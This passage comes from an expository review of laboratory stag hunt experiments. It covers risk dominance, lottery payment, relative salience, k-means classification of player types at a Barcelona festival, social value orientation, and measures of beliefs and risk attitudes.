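| **T = 45** | 84 → 96 (0.69) | 74 → 80 (0.60) | 59 → 40 (0.53) | 43 → 19 (0.47) |
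| **T = 25** | 84 → 97 (0.76) | 81 → 96 (0.68) | 73 → 91 (0.62) | 63 → 57 (0.57) |

Over all the games, stag hunting fell from 61% to 51%. It fell from 48% to 22% in the eight games where hare was risk dominant, but rose from 74% to 80% in the eight where stag was risk dominant. By the last round, the rates in individual games ranged from 9% to 97%, although each equilibrium had the same payoff across all the games, so people were clearly not just picking the better equilibrium.

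Risk dominance alone didn't explain the subjects' choices. With T = 45 and S = 20, stag was risk dominant, but only 40% hunted it in the last round. With T = 85 and S = 40, hare was risk dominant by a wide margin, but 50% hunted stag. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the size of stag's basin of attraction mattered a lot where stag was risk dominant and very little where hare was. The global-games argument instead predicts a jump from all hare to all stag at a basin of 0.5.

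In the table, the last-round rates for the eight games in which hare was risk dominant follow S, the payoff for hunting stag alone, much more closely than they follow the basin. They were between 9% and 19% when S was 10, 11% and 20% when it was 20, 21% and 36% when it was 30, and 50% when it was 40. A low S and a high T both lower the basin, but people seem to have worried more about the low S. A pessimist who looks at the worst case would care about S in this way, and so might someone who dislikes risk. However, paying people in lottery chances, which should have removed that dislike, made little difference.

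### Why identical sessions drift apart

The average rate for a game can hide large differences between groups. With T = 25 and S = 10, the stag rate rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another, although the instructions and payoffs were the same and all the subjects came from the same university.

The likely reason is that both habits sustain themselves once established. In this game, hunting stag earns more than hunting hare if at least 43% of the other players hunt stag. If 60% of a group hunts stag, the hare hunters gradually learn that they would earn more by switching. If only 30% do, the stag hunters gradually learn that they would earn more by hunting hare. A small early difference can therefore lead one group to settle on stag and another on hare.

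Chance can easily produce such a difference. In the first round, 63% of the players in this game hunted stag, but each player saw only one partner's choice. If that rate had continued into the second round, about one player in seven would have met a hare hunter both times and might reasonably have given up on stag. Since 63% is well above 43%, one would still expect most groups to move toward stag. The group that collapsed may have had a bad start, or more members who would hunt stag only if the chance of their partner doing so was higher than 43%.

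People in a session influence one another, which affects how to interpret all of the experiments. By the last round, 70 subjects in four sessions are closer to four independent observations than to 70. Dal Bó and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics, but four sessions are still few when one group can end above 90% and another below 20%.

### One game at a time

People hunted stag more when they played only one game. Dal Bó and colleagues took two of the 16 games and gave each to new groups on its own, again for 15 rounds with a new partner each time. In the game with T = 45 and S = 30, where stag is risk dominant, people hunted stag more often than in the 16-game sessions from the third round on. The contrast was more striking in the game with T = 65 and S = 20, where hare is risk dominant. Stag hunting had fallen to 20% when people played that game alongside 15 other games, but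 it could rise to high levels when they played it on its own.

Mental effort might explain the difference. Sixteen games are a lot to think about, and the results resembled those of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which can work like stag hunts and are also complicated. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues made the single games harder by adding three actions between hare and stag, which gave each game five equilibria. People behaved much as they had in the simple single games, so having more actions to consider doesn't explain the difference, although having more games to consider still might.

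Another possibility is that choices in one game spill over into others. In the first round, people were more likely to hunt stag in a given game if the games next to it on the screen had larger basins. The effect was no longer statistically significant in the last round, though the estimate had not shrunk. This is evidence that people didn't treat the games separately, but it doesn't obviously explain why they hunted stag less often overall. The games next to the two games had average basins of 0.59 and 0.36, almost the same as the 0.60 and 0.38 of the two games themselves. Perhaps bad experiences in the harshest games on the screen discouraged people from hunting stag more than good experiences in the easiest ones encouraged them.

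People can still coordinate on stag when the payoffs vary. Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) had subjects play 75 rounds and changed the payoffs slightly each round. A shared stag was worth 1 unit, a failed hunt nothing, and a hare a random amount x between 0 and 1, so the threshold was x. Devetag and Ortmann report that in the last ten rounds, people hunted stag about 90% of the time even when x was above one half. Games with x above one half have almost the same structure as the one in which Cooper and colleagues saw stag hunting disappear.

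Devetag and Ortmann suggest several reasons. The experimenters also scrambled the labels of the actions, so subjects had to look for a principle instead of just repeating what had worked. In about half of the rounds, stag was risk dominant as well as better for both players, which may have got subjects used to choosing it. Subjects also knew from the instructions that they would stay with the same seven people, so they could expect to play each of them about ten times.

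Devetag and Ortmann conclude from this and other successes that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Much of their case rests on features that experimenters can add to the game, such as messages and lasting partnerships, so whether failure is the exception depends on which situations one thinks are typical. Failure looks rather common without these features. Silva counted 182 sessions with changing partners and no messages, using games in which hare was risk dominant or tied. At least half of the players hunted stag in the first round in 77% of the sessions, but by the last round at least half hunted hare in 71% of them. In 18% of the sessions, at least four fifths were still hunting stag at the end.

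### Paying people in chances to win

Hare might prevail simply because many people dislike risk, which raises their threshold for choosing stag. Dal Bó and colleagues tried to rule this out with a payment method that Roth and Malouf introduced in 1979.

In the lottery version of the 16-game experiment, another 70 subjects earned points that set their percentage chance of winning $35, so 90 points gave a 90% chance. Everyone also received $10 for taking part. If a player in the game with T = 45 and S = 30 thinks the partner is 60% likely to hunt stag, stag gives a 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66% chance of winning, and hare gives 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 60% = 51%. Because players either win the $35 or don't, anyone who follows standard expected utility theory should choose the higher chance, however much they dislike risk, so in theory this payment method makes everyone risk neutral about points.

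The form of payment made very little difference. The stag rate differed significantly between the two forms of payment in three of the 16 games in the first round, and in none in the last round. Three of the eight older experiments, including the one by Cooper and colleagues, had also used lottery payment, and it had no consistent effect there either. In their 2020 working paper, Dal Bó and colleagues concluded that attitudes to risk do not affect behaviour in stag hunts.

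That conclusion is too strong, because the method works only if people combine probabilities as the theory requires. Someone who gives small chances too much weight, or who thinks about points as if they were money, may be no more risk neutral than before. Devetag and Ortmann call the early use of lottery payment by Cooper and colleagues "laudable but problematic". Dal Bó and colleagues were more careful in the version published in 2021, where the abstract calls the payment "an attempt to induce risk neutral preferences".

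The comparison is also imprecise. In the last round the estimated effect of lottery payment was zero, but the standard error was about 13 percentage points, so the true effect could be as large as 25 points in either direction. The first round is a better test because the groups had not yet diverged, and its margin of error is about 10 points. A moderate dislike of risk might not have a larger effect than that. For a player with square-root utility, the threshold in these 16 games rises by at most 10 points, for example from 0.53 to 0.62.

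Making everyone risk-neutral could change individual choices even if the average effect were exactly zero. If some people dislike risk and others enjoy it, some could switch to stag and others to hare, leaving the number choosing stag unchanged. Experiments that measure each person's attitude to risk can test for this directly.

### Same threshold, different behaviour

A more basic challenge to the standard predictors comes from games that they cannot tell apart. Silva discusses two that Kendall used in an experiment published in 2022. After a constant is subtracted from each game so that hunting stag alone pays nothing, the payoffs are:

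| | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-prize game | 14 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Large-prize game | 84 | 0 | 73 | 13 |

In both games, hunting stag earns 11 points more than hunting hare if the partner hunts stag, and 13 points less if the partner doesn't. Both games therefore have a threshold of 0.54 and an optimization premium of 24. The only difference is that a player in the large-prize game gets 70 extra points whenever the partner hunts stag, whatever the player does. Self-interested players have no reason to let these extra points affect their choice, since their choice cannot affect whether they get them.

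Yet the size of the prize did affect what people chose. In the first round, 64% hunted stag in the small-prize game and 81% in the large-prize game. By round 75, it was 50% and 88%. The 50% figure comes from only four sessions. Almost everyone hunted hare in one, everyone hunted stag in another, and the other two were about evenly split. The size of the final gap is therefore uncertain, but groups drifting apart over time cannot explain the gap in the first round.

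Concern for the partner could explain the difference. In the large-prize game, hunting stag gives the partner 70 extra points, and a player who gives the partner's points 18% of the weight would hunt stag even when certain that the partner will hunt hare. In the small-prize game, hunting stag when the partner hunts hare lowers the partner's payoff by 10 points. Alternatively, players may care only about their own points but expect others to find the large prize more attractive, which would also be a good reason to hunt stag.

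Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, separated the effects of payoff dominance and risk dominance in an experiment where subjects made one-shot choices without feedback and were asked what they expected others to do. Each principle had its own effect on choices. Differences in beliefs could explain most of both effects, leaving only a minor role for concern for others or for assuming that other people think like oneself. This supports the idea that a large prize affects choices mainly by changing what people expect of each other.

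Kendall and Silva disagree about which feature of the payoffs is missing from the standard measures. Kendall points to how much better off a player is, on average, when the partner hunts stag rather than hare. Silva thinks it is R − P, how much more a player earns when both hunt stag than when both hunt hare. The pair of games above cannot settle this, because the 70-point gift increases both quantities. In a wider set of 33 games, Silva found that R − P helped predict choices and Kendall's measure did not.

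Silva's own proposal, "relative salience", is that people weigh the most attractive feature of stag, its high payoff, against the most attractive feature of hare, its low risk. To calculate it, one rescales the payoffs so that R = 1 and S = 0, and then works out two numbers:

- salience of stag: e / (e + e^P)
- salience of hare: e^P / (e^P + e^(1 − T))

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and the exponential form is a common way to allow for differences in taste that a researcher can't observe. The salience of stag is high when a shared stag is worth much more than two hares, and the salience of hare is high when a player loses much more by being let down on a stag hunt than by missing a successful one. Relative salience is the salience of stag divided by the salience of hare, and people should favour stag when this ratio is above 1.

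In Cooper and colleagues' game, P and T are both 0.8 after rescaling. The saliences are 0.55 for stag and 0.65 for hare, so relative salience is 0.85 and the formula correctly favours hare. Relative salience is 0.97 in Kendall's small-prize game and 1.38 in the large-prize game. These values fit the results better than identical thresholds do.

Across the ten experiments, relative salience predicted individual choices better than the basin or the optimization premium, and its effect was almost twice as large in the last round as in the first. Most people soon hunted hare when relative salience was below 1, but it had to exceed about 1.15 for stag to keep a majority on average. Relative salience was not a significant predictor when the two saliences were within 5% of each other.

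Relative salience also fits the eight games of Dal Bó and colleagues in which hare was risk dominant better than the basin does. At the end, 10% hunted stag in the game with T = 65 and S = 10, and 50% did in the game with T = 85 and S = 40. Relative salience rises from 1.03 to 1.12 between these two games, while the basin falls from 0.33 to 0.20. But Silva chose the ratio after comparing it with other ways of combining the two numbers on the same experiments, so it would be more convincing if it predicted the results of a new experiment.

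### Steady hares and painful losses

Dubois, Willinger and Van (2008), in *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, examined whether the missing factor was how much each action's payoff varies. Their riskiness ratio is the difference between the two payoffs for hare, T and P, divided by the difference between the two payoffs for stag, R and S. A low ratio means that the payoff for hare depends much less on the partner's choice than the payoff for stag does.

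A later experiment compared three games with the same 0.8 threshold that Battalio and colleagues had used. Lowering the riskiness ratio while keeping the optimization premium fixed made people hunt hare much more often. Raising the premium while keeping the ratio fixed did not change how often people chose each action, but it made them respond more to what had happened before and choose the best reply more often. This suggests that Battalio and colleagues were right about how the premium affects learning, but that something else in their games changed the overall rate of stag hunting.

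The other factor need not be riskiness. In the games that Dubois and colleagues compared, the ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.25, while the advantage of two stags over two hares fell from 73% to 40% of the range between the best and worst payoffs for stag. This was unavoidable because the ratio and the advantage always rise and fall together when the threshold stays at 0.8 and T is larger than P. People may have hunted hare because its payoff was steadier or because the stag had become less worthwhile, and Silva's explanation fits the results about as well as that of Dubois and colleagues.

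Rydval and Ortmann found that players also seem to shift towards stag, though not strongly, when some outcomes lose them money. According to Devetag and Ortmann, this effect is most likely when an action is certain to lose money. If hunting hare always loses money, a player may prefer to risk hunting stag and may expect their partner to feel the same.

### What an average rate can hide

If half of the choices in a game are stag, half of the people may always hunt stag while the other half never do, or everyone may switch back and forth. Whole groups may also have settled on different habits, as they did in two of Kendall's sessions. The difference matters to anyone who wants more cooperation, because raising the prize might persuade people who switch, but it wouldn't change what people do if they always hunt stag, and it might not move people who never do.

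A smooth average can also come from people who each change their behaviour abruptly. Silva notes that Dal Bó and colleagues could describe most of their subjects as hunting stag if its basin is above a certain size. If one person's cut-off is 0.3 and another's is 0.6, the share of stag hunters rises gradually as the basin grows, even though each person switches only once. The cut-offs might differ because people dislike risk to different degrees, expect different things of others, or care differently about their partners, and the average rate is the same in each case.

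To find out whether such differences belong to the person and not just to the game, researchers have to observe the same people in different games. In *Coordination and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) had people play both a stag hunt and repeated games with no fixed end. Those who hunted stag were significantly more likely to cooperate in the repeated games. Dal Bó and Fréchette think these people are less easily put off by strategic uncertainty, though people who care about their partner's earnings might behave the same way.

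## Experiments that classify people by their choices across several games

A player who hunts hare may dislike risk, want to finish ahead of the partner, or expect the partner to hunt hare too. To tell such players apart, some researchers have had the same people play several games and looked for patterns in each person's choices.

### Four games at a festival

In December 2014, Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues recruited 541 visitors over two days at DAU, a games festival in Barcelona, to play on tablets. The participants were 31 years old on average, and almost two thirds were male. They played in groups of 15 to 25 for 13 to 18 rounds, without knowing the number in advance.

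In every round, the software gave each player a new anonymous partner and a new payoff table. Every table had R = 10 and P = 5, and all 121 whole-number combinations of T and S in the grid were equally likely, so a player might face a stag hunt, then a prisoner's dilemma, then a snowdrift game. Two randomly chosen colours stood for the two actions. Players had 40 seconds to pick one, and then saw what they and their partner had earned. After discarding the choices the software made for slow or missing players, the researchers had 8,366 decisions, or about 15 per person.

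Players earned a ticket for every 40 points in a raffle for four €50 shopping coupons, and most often ended up with two tickets. If the average was also about two, there were about 1,100 tickets for €200 in prizes, so a ticket was worth about 18 cents and a point about half a cent.

People cooperated in 80% of the harmony games, 46% of the stag hunts, 40% of the snowdrift games and 29% of the prisoner's dilemmas, each with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The stag hunt rate showed no trend over the rounds. Each player met only about three stag hunts, usually with different payoffs, so a group had little chance to settle on stag or hare as groups do when they repeat one game.

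### How the algorithm formed groups

Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues did not decide in advance what kinds of players to look for. They described each person by four numbers, the shares of harmony, snowdrift, stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma games in which that person cooperated. Someone with the numbers 1, 0, 0.67 and 0 cooperated in every harmony game, in two thirds of the stag hunts and nowhere else. The four numbers work like coordinates, so people who play alike lie close together. A standard algorithm called k-means clustering then divided the people into groups:

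1. Choose a number of groups, k, and pick k starting points to serve as the centres of the groups.
2. Put each person in the group with the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of the group's members.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes group.

This procedure always produces k groups, even if people don't really fall into groups, so the researchers needed a way to choose k. They used the Davies-Bouldin index, which is low when groups are compact and far apart. For each pair of groups, one calculates the average distance of each group's members from its centre, adds the two averages, and divides the sum by the distance between the centres. Each group's score is its highest ratio, which comes from the group hardest to tell apart from it, and the index is the average of these scores.

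Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues tried every number of groups from 2 to 20, running the algorithm 200 times for each with different starting points. The index was lowest at five or six groups. They chose five because the results varied much less from run to run than with six.

### Four rules and a remainder

The algorithm only sorts people into groups, so the researchers had to interpret the groups themselves. They mapped how often each group cooperated at each of the 121 payoff tables and looked for a simple rule that would produce the same map. They found a rule for four of the groups. Members of the fifth, which they called "undefined", cooperated about half the time whatever the game.

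| Type | Share of players | Cooperates if | Harmony | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | S ≥ T | sometimes | no | no | no |
| Pessimist | 21% | S > P | yes | yes | no | no |
| Optimist | 20% | T < R | yes | no | yes | no |
| Trustful | 17% | always | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Undefined | 12% | half the time, in any game | half | half | half | half |

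Optimists follow the maximax rule, choosing the action with the highest possible payoff. They hunt stag because it can bring 10 points, but they defect in the snowdrift game, where T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, is more than 10. Pessimists follow the maximin rule, choosing the action that avoids the lowest payoff, so they hunt hare in the stag hunt and cooperate in the snowdrift game.

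Envious players avoid any action that could leave them with less than their partner. A player who cooperates while the partner defects gets S and the partner gets T, so cooperating carries this risk whenever T is larger than S. This is true of every stag hunt, snowdrift game and prisoner's dilemma, and of some harmony games. In the harmony game with T = 8 and S = 7, cooperating earns 2 points more than defecting whatever the partner does, but an envious player still defects because a lone cooperator would get 7 while the partner got 8.

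If everyone follows their group's rule exactly, the shares in the table imply a cooperation rate for each game, though the paper does not report these rates. In the stag hunt, optimists and trustful players cooperate, and undefined players cooperate half the time, which gives 20 + 17 + 6 = 43%. In the snowdrift game, pessimists cooperate instead of optimists, which gives 21 + 17 + 6 = 44%. In the prisoner's dilemma, only trustful and undefined players cooperate, which gives 17 + 6 = 23%. In the harmony game, optimists, pessimists and trustful players all cooperate, undefined players cooperate half the time, and the envious cooperate at 19 of the 25 payoff tables, which gives 87%.

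| Game | Cooperation if everyone followed the rules | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 43% | 46% |
| Snowdrift | 44% | 40% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 23% | 29% |
| Harmony | 87% | 80% |

The rules predict the cooperation rate to within 7 percentage points in every game, which is reasonably close for such crude descriptions. This isn't an independent test, though, because the share of people in each group comes from the same choices that the rules are supposed to explain. The gaps are more informative because they show where people depart from the rules. Occasional mistakes would push every rate toward 50%, which could explain why people cooperated more than predicted in the prisoner's dilemma and less in the harmony game. Mistakes can't explain the gap in the snowdrift game, where the observed rate is further from 50% than the predicted one. The pessimists may be responsible, because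 their choices fitted their rule worst of any group.

### How stable the groups are

Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues checked the five groups in several ways. They ran the algorithm 2,000 times and compared the groupings from different runs, using a score of 1 for identical groupings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average score was 0.97. They also removed players at random. Five remained the best number of groups with up to 300 of the 541 players (55%) removed, but the pattern began to weaken with 400 removed. Leaving out everyone's first two rounds, when players were still learning how the game worked, made the case for five groups clearer.

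As another check, they pooled all 8,366 choices and gave each player a new random set from the pool. The shuffled data had no best number of groups, so the original pattern can't be an accident of the algorithm. But this test is rather easy to pass, because drawing from a single pool removes the differences between games as well as those between people. The shuffled players cooperate about as often in the prisoner's dilemma as in the harmony game. A harder test would shuffle the choices within each game. This would preserve the overall cooperation rates of 80%, 46%, 40% and 29%, so any groups that disappeared would have to depend on how individuals combine their choices.

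The types did not differ significantly in age or gender, which suggests that labels such as "pessimist" and "envious" don't simply reflect those traits. Each person took part only once, so none of the checks show whether people would be classified as the same type a month later.

### How much three stag hunts can reveal

About a fifth of the payoff tables were stag hunts, so each player met about three on average, and around 3% would have met none. Someone who decides by tossing a coin makes the same choice three times in a row a quarter of the time. Three choices per person are therefore enough to describe a large group, but too few to classify any one visitor with confidence.

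The experiment's measure of risk aversion seems to confirm the groups' names. It is the share of a player's snowdrift and stag hunt games in which the player made the cautious choice, which is cooperating in the snowdrift game and hunting hare in the stag hunt. Combining the two games is sensible because a player who always defects would look cautious on the stag hunt alone. Pessimists scored 0.73, optimists 0.32, and the other groups between 0.52 and 0.54.

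The index uses the same choices that put people in their groups. A perfect pessimist scores 1 by definition, a perfect optimist 0, and a player who always cooperates or always defects in both games about 0.5. The scores therefore add no information about how these people feel about risk, which would need a separate measure, such as a choice between a lottery and a sure payment. They do measure how closely people followed the rules for their groups. Pessimists departed from theirs in about 27% of their stag hunts and snowdrift games, and optimists in about 32%. Someone choosing at random would depart from either rule half the time. New choices would probably fit less well, since the algorithm picked the groups to fit the original ones.

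### Players the groups could hide

Nobody asked the visitors what they expected their partners to do, so it is hard to tell a pessimist from a well-informed player. Suppose a visitor cares only about points, does not mind risk, and knows the average cooperation rates of 46% in stag hunts and 40% in snowdrift games. By the threshold formula, this visitor should hunt stag at 10 of the 25 stag hunt tables and cooperate at about 17 of the 25 snowdrift tables. Those rates, 40% and roughly 70%, would most likely place the visitor among the pessimists, even though the visitor's expectations match how people played on average.

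Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues report finding no purely rational type. This is true of the rules they matched to the groups, but their method could hardly have found such a type. The algorithm uses only each player's average for each game, so it can't distinguish a player who hunts stag when the threshold is low from one who hunts stag equally often but at random.

The same limitation weakens what they say about level-k reasoning. In level-k theory, level-0 players choose at random, and players at each higher level choose the best reply to the level just below. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues treat the undefined group as level 0 and point out that the best reply to it matches none of the other groups. By the equal-odds test, however, the best reply to a partner who cooperates half the time is to cooperate in roughly half of the stag hunts and half of the snowdrift games on this grid.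 A level-1 player who meets three stag hunts might therefore draw three where cooperating is the best reply and look like an optimist, or three where it isn't and look like a pessimist.

There is even a hint of level-1 reasoning in the data. Across the whole grid, the cooperation rate depended almost entirely on S − T, the gap between what a lone cooperator and the partner earn. The researchers suggest that people may care about ending up ahead of their partner. But against a partner who tosses a coin, cooperating earns (5 + S − T)/2 points more than defecting, on average. Players who only want points, and have no idea what their partner will do, would therefore respond to S − T as well. (The mixture of types also reproduces the pattern, as the researchers showed in a simulation, so at least three explanations fit it.)

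One difference between these explanations can be tested: if everyone follows a fixed rule, the rate of stag hunting should be the same whatever the values of T and S. In the 16 stag hunts that Dal Bó and colleagues gave to students at Brown University, first-round rates ran from 39% to 84%, so the students did not all follow fixed rules. However, they saw the games side by side, which may have drawn their attention to the differences.

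### Is it envy?

The label "envious", given to the largest group, is the least certain. Outside the harmony game, envious players always defect, but a self-interested player with suitable beliefs could do the same. Only harmony games in which T is larger than S separate the two, because self-interested players would cooperate in them and envious players would defect. Just 6 of the 121 payoff tables are of this kind. The average player met fewer than one of them, and all the envious players together would have made only about 120 choices in them. There is therefore little evidence that the group as a whole behaves enviously, and none for many of its members.

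Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues mention status-seeking and lack of trust as other possible motives. Lack of trust doesn't explain much by itself, because in a harmony game cooperating earns more even if the partner defects. A wish to win is more plausible. The players were visitors to a games festival, the instructions usually called the other player "your opponent", and giving up 2 points to stay ahead cost them about one cent. In the first round, players chose stag 61% of the time in the Brown experiment and 46% in Barcelona, although in both experiments about as many games favoured hare as stag. A more competitive mood in Barcelona could explain the difference, but so could many other things about the two groups.

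Some players may also have misread the tables. The tutorial worked through two examples, and in both of them the players had chosen different colours. Someone who went on to consider only such outcomes would compare S, the payoff for cooperating alone, with T, the payoff for defecting alone, and pick the larger. This is exactly the envious rule, and it needs no envy. Confusion of some kind was not rare, since between 5% and 10% of players mostly chose the action that earned them less in the harmony game or the prisoner's dilemma, where the better choice doesn't depend on the partner. (In the prisoner's dilemma, of course, some of them may have been generous.)

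The label "Trustful" has a similar problem, which the researchers acknowledge. Trust could explain cooperation in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who trusts the partner to cooperate still earns more by defecting. Players who cooperate there must have some other reason, such as goodwill or a sense of what is right.

### Measuring goodwill without a game

Psychologists have an older way of sorting people, in which the partner makes no choice. Paul Van Lange and his co-authors define social value orientation as "stable preferences for certain patterns of outcomes for oneself and others". Prosocial people try to make both results high and equal, individualistic people try to make their own result high, and competitive people try to get as far ahead of the other person as possible.

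The usual test has nine questions about dividing money with a stranger. In an example from *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, the options are 500 for oneself and 100 for the other person, 500 for each, or 560 for oneself and 330 for the other. A competitive person takes the first because it gives the largest lead over the other person, a prosocial person takes the second, and an individualist takes the third. Anyone who makes at least six choices of the same type is classified as that type. The stranger makes no choices, so the answers don't depend on what the person expects others to do.

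Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues did not give their players this test, but they suggest parallels between envious players and competitive people, trustful players and altruists, and optimists and cooperative people. They find no counterpart for pessimists. The parallel for optimists doesn't fit very well, because a player who wants the highest total for the pair should cooperate in every prisoner's dilemma on the grid, whatever the partner does, but optimists defect. They also suggest that optimists may be team reasoners, but a team reasoner would cooperate in these games too, since two cooperators earn 20 points in total and a cooperator and a defector earn at most 19. On that evidence, team reasoners are more likely to be among the trustful.

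*Inducing Cooperative Behavior among Proselfs versus Prosocials* (Boone, Declerck and Kiyonari, 2010) examines how social value orientation affects play in an assurance game. Its three experiments, with 322 people in all, used a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the incentives to cooperate are weak, and a one-shot assurance game, where they are strong. Some players also received signals that their partner could be trusted. Among "proselfs", people who are individualistic or competitive, the stronger incentives greatly increased cooperation but the trust signals did not. As the theory implies, then, selfish people do not necessarily hunt hare.

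It is more surprising that trust made no difference to the selfish players. They should hunt stag only if they are confident enough in their partner, so one might expect trust to matter most to them. *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game* cites only one earlier study that measured trust and stag hunting in the same people, apparently this one, and reports that general trust predicted cooperation only among prosocial players. This may be because general trust is a poor measure of what people expect in a stag hunt. A selfish player may think that strangers are unreliable and still expect them to hunt stag, because doing so benefits them. The article also mentions a meta-analysis that fits this explanation, in which trust mattered less in games where the players' interests conflicted less.

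### Looking for the types again

The most direct way to test the Barcelona types would be a second experiment with new people, but the group had not run one by 2018. *Citizen Social Lab* (Vicens, Perelló and Duch, 2018) lists 15 experiments that had used the same software since 2013, with 2,821 participants. Several designs were used more than once, including a set of games about mental health care played in four Catalan towns, where rates of cooperation and trust did not differ significantly. The four-game design is listed once, with the same 8,366 decisions but 524 valid participants instead of 541. None of the other experiments includes a stag hunt, so they can't show whether optimists and pessimists would appear again.

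At the festival, an actor dressed as the experiment's main character, in this case "Dr. Brain", usually recruited visitors. The researchers presented experiments as games to attract people who would never come to a university laboratory. This gave them a much wider range of ages than a student sample, but the atmosphere may have encouraged people to play to win.

Other evidence supports the more modest idea that people differ in lasting ways. *Cooperation in public goods games predicts behavior in incentive-matched binary dilemmas* (Mullett, McDonald and Brown, 2019) compared people's behavior in a public goods game, where players contribute to a shared fund, with their behavior in a two-action game with matching incentives. How much people cooperated in the public goods game predicted how they behaved in the two-action game. These players moved second and already knew what the other person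 had done, so their consistency can't come from a habit of expecting the best or the worst of others and must reflect something closer to goodwill. The Barcelona types mix such expectations with goodwill.

### Using stag hunts to predict teamwork

If stag hunting reflects a lasting trait, it should also predict a person's later choices in a different task. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (Gill, Prowse and Reddinger, 2025) tested this with 606 students at Purdue University. The researchers publicly named their predictors before collecting the data, so they could not search through many measures and report the one that happened to work.

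The students first played seven stag hunts with changing partners, and did not learn the results. A shared stag was worth 70 points, a failed hunt 10, and a hare a fixed amount between 20 and 60, whatever the partner did. The threshold therefore ranged from 0.17 to 0.83. From these choices the researchers calculated each student's Coordination Attraction Score:

score = (sum of stag's basins of attraction in the games where the student hunted stag) / (sum of the basins in all seven games)

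The score is 0 for someone who never hunts stag and 1 for someone who always does. Hunting stag adds more to the score when the payoffs favour it. A student who hunts stag only in the four games that favour it most scores 0.74, while one who does so only in the four that favour it least scores 0.40. The weights help separate people who respond to the payoffs from people who choose at random, which the averages in the Barcelona experiment can't do.

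The students then formed pairs for matches of three rounds. At the start of each round, both could spend 15 points to increase the pair's "team skill" by b points for the rest of the match, where b was an even number from 2 to 20 that changed between matches. Next, each chose a team task or an individual task. If both chose the team task, each earned the current level of team skill, which started at 87. A player who chose the individual task always earned 73, and one who chose the team task alone earned 17. Before anyone invests, this is a stag hunt with a threshold of 0.8. An investment raises earnings only when both players choose the team task.

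In rounds where investing would pay off for someone who could count on the partner to choose the team task, students who scored one standard deviation higher invested 4 percentage points more often, compared with an overall rate of 65%. Gill and colleagues found no sign of an effect in the other rounds, so high scorers were not simply more willing to spend. Pairs whose average score was one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to make the best possible choices throughout a match, which 43% of pairs did.

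Students who were better at reading other people also invested slightly more. On a test of recognizing emotions from photographs of eyes, a score one standard deviation higher went with 2 points more investment. The stag hunt score seemed to account for only about a fifth of that effect. Performance on a reasoning test made even less difference.

Like Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues, Gill and colleagues used an algorithm to look for groups, but they grouped matches instead of people. Their algorithm determined the number of groups and could leave out unusual cases, whereas k-means assigns every case to a group. It found seven kinds of match and left 15% of matches unclassified. In five kinds, almost everyone chose the team task, and these kinds differed mainly in how much and for how long the players invested. Coordination broke down in the other two. The players' average score helped predict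 which kind of match they would have.

Overall, the Purdue students chose the team task 86% of the time, whereas stag hunting almost disappeared in the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, where the threshold was also 0.8. The Purdue students kept the same partner for three rounds, and their instructions called one option the "team task". The students could also make that option more attractive by investing. If both invested once when b was 20, the threshold fell from 0.8 to about 0.51. When one student invested, the partner was 10 percentage points more likely to choose the team task in that round, apparently because the investment was reassuring.

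The payoffs mattered far more than the differences between people. Each extra point of b raised the rate of investment by about 4 percentage points, the same as one standard deviation in the stag hunt score, and b varied by 18 points. The score also doesn't explain why some students hunt stag more than others, because Gill and colleagues measured neither attitudes to risk nor expectations about partners. A high scorer might enjoy taking risks, trust other people, or want the pair to do well.

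## Experiments that measure beliefs and risk attitudes

People may avoid hunting stag because they dislike gambling or because they doubt their partner. Several research groups have measured both attitudes in the same people to tell these reasons apart. Unlike the Barcelona risk index, these measures come from tasks separate from the game. They can also help show whether paying people in lottery chances made little difference only because its effects on cautious and adventurous players cancelled out.

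### Price lists and scored predictions

Researchers usually measure risk attitudes with a price list, a series of choices between a riskier and a safer option in which the odds or the prizes change from row to row. Neumann and Vogt (2009), in *Do Players' Beliefs or Risk Attitudes Determine The Equilibrium Selections*, designed theirs to resemble a stag hunt as closely as possible. In their game, a shared stag was worth 200 points and a failed stag hunt nothing. A hare was worth 120 if the partner hunted stag and 150 if the partner also hunted hare. For a player who maximizes expected points, the threshold belief that the partner will hunt stag is therefore 150/(150 + 80), or about 0.65.

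The lotteries had the same four payoffs, but a known chance took the partner's place. In the 70% row, for example, the riskier lottery paid 200 with a 70% chance and otherwise nothing, while the safer one paid 120 with a 70% chance and otherwise 150. The 36 participants chose as follows in the five rows with the best odds:

| Chance that the riskier lottery pays 200 | Chose the riskier lottery | Chose the safer lottery | Indifferent |
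|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31 | 5 | 0 |
| 80% | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| 70% | 16 | 17 | 3 |
| 60% | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 50% | 0 | 30 | 6 |

A person's threshold when only luck is involved is the lowest chance at which they take the riskier lottery. Someone who cares only about expected points would take it at 70% but not at 60%, while someone with square-root utility would need a chance of about 79%.

To measure first-order beliefs, Neumann and Vogt asked players which action their partner had chosen and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. They paid for the answers by a quadratic scoring rule. If c is the stated confidence as a fraction, a correct guess earns 1 − (1 − c)² of the prize and a wrong guess earns 1 − c². A player who says 70 gets 91% of the prize if the guess is right and 51% if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the average share is

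q(1 − (1 − c)²) + (1 − q)(1 − c²)

which is largest when c = q. Players who want as much money as possible on average should therefore report exactly what they believe.

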